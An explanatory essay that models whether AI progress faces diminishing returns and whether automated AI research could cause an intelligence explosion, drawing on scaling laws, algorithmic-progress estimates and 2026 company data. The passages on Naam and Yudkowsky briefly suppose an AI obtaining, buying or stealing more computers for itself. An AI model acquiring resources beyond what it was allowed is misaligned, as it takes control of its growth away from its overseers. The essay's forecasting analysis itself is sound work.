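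### Why progress has been fast anyway

Rapid progress is compatible with diminishing returns because developers kept multiplying their inputs. With Hoffmann's exponent, a 12-fold yearly increase in effective compute removes 32 percent of the remaining avoidable loss every year, even though each additional unit of compute achieves less. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the yearly reduction would fall to 16 percent.

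*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes Grace's finding that in chess, Go and several other fields, better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress as faster hardware, or somewhat less. The usual estimate for language models is much higher. Ho and colleagues calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

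In their work on the origin of this progress, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure by training small models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave an expected combined gain of 21.7 times, but using the improvements together gave only 7.9 times.

The benefit of one improvement depended heavily on the size of the model. Before 2017, language researchers often used LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. Since then most have used transformers, which can process many tokens at once. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The two designs have different exponents, so the gap widens as models get better.

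Extrapolated to 2023 budgets of about 10²² operations, this difference alone would be worth a factor of 352. Hoffmann's better balance between model size and text would multiply that by 3.7, and the remaining improvements by about 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360-fold. This total is within a factor of seven of Ho's estimate. The first two changes, whose value depends on scale, account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

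These large numbers are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters. The share due to scale remained above half when the researchers varied the difference in exponents by 25 percent, but a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The researchers also ran no experiments on training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han consider data the main source of recent gains.

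Ord claims that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the scaling law and leave its exponent unchanged. The experiments seem to support this for the changes to transformers that Gundlach and colleagues tested, since early and modern versions scaled almost identically. But the switch from LSTMs to transformers seems to contradict it because, like alpha-beta pruning, that switch made each further doubling of compute more useful.

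Some of what people call algorithmic progress is another effect of spending if the gains depend on scale. If developers adopted one new design, made no further discoveries and kept increasing their budgets, their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap widens with scale. It wouldn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers. The threefold yearly gain in Ord's calculation might therefore shrink if compute stopped growing.

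*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that past algorithmic progress helped more at large scales. Forecasters usually multiply algorithmic quality by training compute, so that doubling either has the same effect. The paper considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Experiments on small models can't establish how close reality is to that extreme.

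Inference prices are a separate check because they measure the cost of reaching a fixed score. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell 3.2-fold a year (range 1.5 to 6.8) for models that anyone may download and run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate half the weight in its measure of efficiency and divides the rest among three others. It also notes that the rate is close to estimates for pre-training. Better methods have therefore been making fixed abilities cheaper, even if the gains at the frontier depended partly on scale.

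### Can small budgets catch up?

If returns to compute diminish, large developers should eventually gain little from outspending everyone else. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* models this by comparing a developer that spends $1,000 on each model with a leading company that starts with the same budget and increases it 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year.

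With Hoffmann's exponent, the company's advantage in loss reaches 0.12 after a year and peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. By the tenth year it has shrunk to 0.09, although the company by then spends about 336,000 times as much. With Kaplan's smaller exponent, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

The conclusion assumes that both developers gain equally from new algorithms, an assumption that the experiments with LSTMs and transformers cast doubt on. A 20-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 1.3-fold a year. If the small developer's algorithms improved at that rate while the company's still improved 2.8-fold a year, the gap after ten years would be 0.32 instead of 0.09. This calculation overstates the problem, because the 20-fold figure is for far less computing power than $1,000 buys, but even a smaller difference between the two rates would delay the small developer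 in catching up.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons to doubt their own conclusion. Their model assumes that every system is learning to predict the same body of human text, but reinforcement learning and machine-generated data can teach skills that are not in that text. Small differences in loss might also decide a competition between two systems. Finally, the company keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row.

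The evidence the researchers collected is mixed. On a general knowledge test, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens narrowed the gap with the best models overall. But when the researchers grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew. Cheap models may be catching up mainly because companies that can afford large training runs have learned to offer the resulting models at lower prices.

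## Does the argument show that AI progress must stay slow?

AI could change the world quickly even if computing power has diminishing returns. Someone who expects slow change also has to assume that small gains in ability have small effects, and that AI systems won't speed up AI research enough to offset the diminishing returns.

### Small advantages and repeated contests

According to the complexity argument that *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes, the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so its rewards are only slightly greater. On this view, slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run, and the little differences made by many AIs add up to a small total. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but considers every premise about tasks and rewards doubtful or false. He disputes what complexity theory implies and also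 argues that a slight advantage can bring a large reward.

In many competitions, the prize depends on who does better, not on how much better. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. Small improvements can also bring large gains when profit margins are thin. If a shipping company earns $100 for every $97 it spends, cutting its costs by 1.5 percent raises its profit by nearly half.

Branwen also considers a match between Magnus Carlsen, at his peak chess rating of 2,882, and the program Komodo, which was rated 3,358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

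The table shows whether this reply holds for smaller advantages. It assumes that there are no draws, that one game doesn't affect the next, and that whoever wins more games wins the match.

| Rating lead | Chance of winning one game | 5 games | 101 games | 1,001 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Elo | 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 35 Elo | 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 100 Elo | 64% | 75% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

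Pachi gained 100 Elo from a single doubling of computing power in the middle of its range. That doubling would make it almost certain to win a 101-game match against a previously equal opponent. A lead of 7 Elo would leave the result uncertain even after a thousand games.

The reply therefore depends on the kind of contest. If every game has its own prize, a player who wins 51 percent of the games gets 51 percent of the prizes, however many games there are. Repetition also doesn't help a player with a weakness that an opponent can exploit every time. KataGo is far stronger than its attacker in ordinary play, but a longer match would make its defeat more certain.

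Advantages can also compound. After 50 years, money that earns 6 percent a year grows to 1.6 times as much as money that earns 5 percent. Branwen gives scientific work as another example, because its output may depend on several qualities multiplied together. Someone who is 10 percent better in each of ten such qualities would produce 2.6 times as much. But if one of the ten limits output, improving the other nine doesn't increase it.

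In his post on CITP's blog, Felten points out that computing power improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence. People value computing for what it does for things like their health, and each doubling has improved those only slightly. This is compatible with Branwen's examples, which are about who wins, because nobody gains an advantage when everyone gets faster computers at once.

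Branwen's broadest example is the human brain. It has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and he doubts that people are 113 times as intelligent as cats on any absolute scale. Yet humans have remade the planet, so diminishing returns to neurons evidently did not prevent huge consequences. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people, though, so the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation.

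Finally, AIs are easy to copy. Producing a human Go champion takes more than 15 years of training and a search through millions of children, while running a second copy of AlphaZero takes only another computer. Many modestly capable AIs could therefore have a large total effect, at least on work that can be split into separate jobs.

### When does self-improvement speed up?

When AI systems do AI research, each improvement helps them find the next one, but the easiest improvements also run out. A simple way to model these opposing effects is the equation

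dI/dt = Iᵏ

where I is the ability of the AI systems, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and k is the strength of the feedback. The table sets I to 1 at the start. One unit of time is how long the systems would take to double their ability if they kept working at their initial speed.

| k | Ability at time t | Length of the first three doublings | Ability at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1, 2, 4 | 11 |
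| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | 36 |
| 1 | eᵗ | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 / (1 − t/2)² | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 | infinite at time 2 |

When k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but ability still grows without limit. When k is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When k is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. No real system could reach infinite ability, so physical limits or some shortage would have to lower k before then.

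The value of k doesn't determine how many years AI progress takes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) compares linear growth while humans build AI with exponential growth once AIs improve themselves, and warns that the constants may matter. For example, suppose two systems start at 100. People add 10 points a year to one, while the other improves itself by 5 percent a year. The self-improving system falls behind at first and takes about 25 years to catch up.

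The essay also questions whether the rate of improvement should be proportional to intelligence. Human researchers are improving systems much less intelligent than themselves, whereas a self-improving AI has to improve something as intelligent as it is. The author finds the speed of digital minds a stronger reason to expect an intelligence explosion. If AIs worked 100 times as fast as people, even research that took them a century of their own time would take one calendar year.

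The measured value of k also depends on the scale used to measure ability. If ability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same history gives a k of 1 for ability and 0 for its logarithm. But if ability becomes infinite in finite time, so does its logarithm, which means an explosion would appear on both scales.

### Felten's argument from chess

In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Felten replied that chess ratings had risen in a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, a machine's performance as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence:

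dI/dt = log I

Intelligence is then roughly proportional to T log T after a long time T. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, it grows 15-fold, only somewhat more than the tenfold growth of a straight line.

The argument uses a scale like that of computing power for a machine's intelligence and a scale like that of Elo ratings for its performance as a designer. The choice of scale greatly affects the result. If a program gains 100 Elo with each doubling of computing power, its odds of winning grow as computing power to the power 0.83. If the speed of design follows these odds instead of the rating, k is 0.83, and ability eventually grows as almost the sixth power of time, or about 760,000-fold for every tenfold increase in time.

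That still isn't an explosion, but the figures for Hex would give one. Jones's Hex programs gained 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.25. There is no obvious reason to think that either ratings or odds measure how fast a machine can do research, so we can't tell from game records which side of the threshold AI research is on.

Chess computers also improved with outside help, as people kept supplying faster hardware and writing better programs. In Felten's equation, only the machine's own intelligence drives its growth. According to CITP's post, nobody can know whether machine design resembles chess, but Felten, who had studied complexity theory, found the resemblance very plausible and thought the burden was on people who predict an explosion to prove otherwise.

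### Naam's square law

Under Naam's rule, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so each AI designs one less intelligent than itself. If a team with an intelligence of 1 designs an AI with an intelligence of 2, the next three AIs have intelligences of 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09.

But by this rule the team should only have been able to design an AI with an intelligence of 1. To do better, the team must have had something its AI lacked, such as more time or hardware. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen adds that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor using very little computation.

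Naam used a more consistent starting point in a second post, which discussed a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart. In this version, a designer with an intelligence of 1 can create an AI with an intelligence of 2. Suppose every designer starts from scratch, has the same amount of time and works at a rate proportional to its intelligence. The square law then gives successive AIs intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching a limit of 4. Self-improvement still runs out, as Naam claimed, but only as the AI approaches four times the intelligence of the original designer.

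Even this limit comes from the assumption that every designer starts from scratch. Researchers normally build on earlier results. Suppose instead that reaching intelligence I takes a total of I² units of work, and that the AI completes I units per year. Then

d(I²)/dt = I, so dI/dt = ½

and intelligence grows in a straight line without limit. The square law therefore rules out an explosion when resources are fixed, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop. If difficulty instead grows in proportion to intelligence, the same calculation gives exponential growth, and if it grows as the cube, intelligence grows as the square root of time.

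Naam's second calculation also leaves out hardware improvements that come from elsewhere. Branwen objects that an AI isn't limited to a fixed amount of computing power, since it could obtain more. He also denies that a "singularity" requires endless growth. Self-improvement that stopped well above the human level could still have enormous consequences, just as a runaway train is out of control long before it approaches the speed of light.

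### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the disagreement as a question about returns on reinvestment. If people or machines put a certain amount of mental work into improving AI, how much more mental work can the improved AI do?

His first illustration is the nuclear reactor built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and neutron activity doubled every two minutes. If each had led to slightly fewer than one, the reaction would not have sustained itself. Activity doubled this slowly because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that came out after a delay. If prompt neutrons, the ones released immediately, had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, activity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

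A multiplication factor above 1 produces exponential growth, which corresponds to k = 1 in the growth equation, not k > 1. The comparison with uranium shows how a small change can turn a process that dies out into one that grows, and why the delay between rounds matters. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that intelligence must behave the same way.

He also describes the pessimistic case, in which an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gets a return of log w. If w is a million, the return is 13.8. Reinvesting it raises the next return from log 1,000,000 to log 1,000,013.8, a gain of about 0.00001, so growth stops almost at once.

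Yudkowsky's main evidence against such steep diminishing returns comes from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits this is greatly oversimplified. He also argues that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could.

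The 2012 essay *Why AI may not foom* had already challenged the evidence from evolution. Natural selection could increase the number of neurons, the connections between them and the food available for thinking, and the benefits of these changes may have multiplied each other. But an AI confined to its existing hardware can improve only its software. This objection is weaker against an AI that can buy or steal more computers, which Yudkowsky considers possible.

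According to the essay, growth is steady if each doubling of software quality takes twice as much work as the previous one, slows if it takes more, and speeds up if it takes less. Even steady growth might be slow. In the essay's example, the world's researchers need 80 years to produce an AI as capable as all of them together. That AI adds one more year's worth of research each year, so its software takes about 58 years to double in quality. However, the calculation assumes that quality is proportional to years of research, and later measurements of AI software show much faster growth.

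### Forethought's threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure whether AI research meets this condition. It considers AI systems that can do every part of AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. Its key quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much mental work.

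In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings instead take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

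The two quantities are related by k = 2 − 1/r, so the threshold is at r = 1. When researchers build on earlier work, Naam's square law corresponds to r = 0.5. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month. Forethought suggests that each doubling would take roughly a month or two early in fully automated research, compared with about six months in 2025.

| r | k | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software after 12 months |
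|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 times | 13 times as good |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 times | 46 times |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 4,096 times |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 times | growth without limit after 3.4 months |

Even below the threshold, progress could be fast for a while. With an r of 0.7, software would improve 46-fold in a year, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. Forethought thinks this may be comparable to the yearly progress of leading AI systems from hardware, spending and software combined, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

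To estimate r, Forethought relied largely on calculations by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field to represent research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant field, but its estimate of r there ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't establish that r is above 1. Chess, the field behind Felten's argument, is the only one with a central estimate below 1.

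Forethought then adjusted the figures by judgement. These studies mostly measure how much less computation software needs for a given result, and leave out many new abilities and the benefits of better prompting and fine-tuning. Allowing for these omissions, Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had growing computing power in the past, which a software explosion on fixed hardware would lack. The final range extends from Naam's straight-line growth to a rapid explosion.

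### Do experiments need more computing power?

Computing power matters here because AI researchers learn much of what they know by running experiments. If their computing power has grown over the years, estimates that count only people overstate how much the people contributed. Suppose that software doubled 1.4 times while the number of researchers doubled once and the computing power for experiments doubled three times. If people and computers contributed equally, total research effort doubled twice. That lowers r from 1.4 to 0.7, which changes the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

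Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. In their main model the two were good substitutes, so many AI researchers could keep making progress on existing hardware. In an alternative model, which allowed for the growing cost of experiments at the largest scale, the two were hardly substitutes. A company with ten times as many AI researchers and the same computers would then progress no faster. Data on wages and research computing were limited, and the results don't settle which model is closer to the truth.

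Forethought suggests several ways around the shortage. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same machines. AI researchers could also check experiments for mistakes beforehand and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Researchers can sometimes use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

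However, researchers who could run only small experiments might underestimate an invention like the transformer or miss it altogether. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over older networks was much larger at low loss than at high loss. Forethought also acknowledges that past researchers may have made the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware. If hardware were fixed, researchers would have no new scales to explore.

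Training takes time as well, often several months for a leading model. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to make it better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole development process, including these delays, how much AI helps research, and how much harder improvements become. As in Yudkowsky's reactor, a long delay can make growth slow even when the feedback sustains itself.

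Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements that let the same hardware do more AI research from those that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. By Amdahl's law, if people have to do 10 percent of the work, even infinitely fast AI makes research at most ten times as fast. Halving the human share to 5 percent raises the limit to 20 times. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those shortages would prevent an intelligence explosion.

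### How strong is the feedback now?

AI companies reported in 2026 that their systems were doing a growing share of research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of the company's coding agent. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August.

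These are the companies' own figures, and they measure code and spending more directly than discoveries. If writing code took 40 percent of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the researcher would work only 1.5 times as fast overall. Some of the extra code may also be work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant. Its staff assessed Claude's choices against those of human researchers, and the Mythos Preview version did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

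Tests outside the companies have found smaller contributions from AI. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. The Decoder, a news site, reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain, although METR considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from a highly optimised version. AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

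One explanation is that the agents mainly find the improvements people would have found most easily. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The robot saves a lot of work at first, but helps less once only the high apples are left.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, combines the available evidence in one rough calculation. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on models' results on many tests. A model gains about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles, and the economists assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so doubling efficiency requires doubling effort.

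With these values, the feedback sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at 15 percent per point roughly doubles research effort, enough to find the next doubling just as quickly. Unlike k, the result of this test doesn't depend on the units of ability. If Epoch doubled the number of points on its scale, doubling efficiency would add 9 points instead of 4.5, but each point would raise research effort by about half as much, so the result would be the same.

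The economists estimated the actual effect at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

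The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. Human labour is also only part of research. If researchers account for a third of research costs, making them four times as productive increases total research effort by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

Other assumptions would lead to the opposite conclusion. The average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would amount to 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Some researchers also put algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if the growth of research effort were unchanged. But another published estimate, 2.5-fold a year, would raise the threshold to 18 percent.

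An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress might then depend on improving the other process, on new data or on more hardware. Growing revenue could pay for more data and hardware, an effect the 15 percent calculation leaves out.

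In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists described their calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They did not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck was overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
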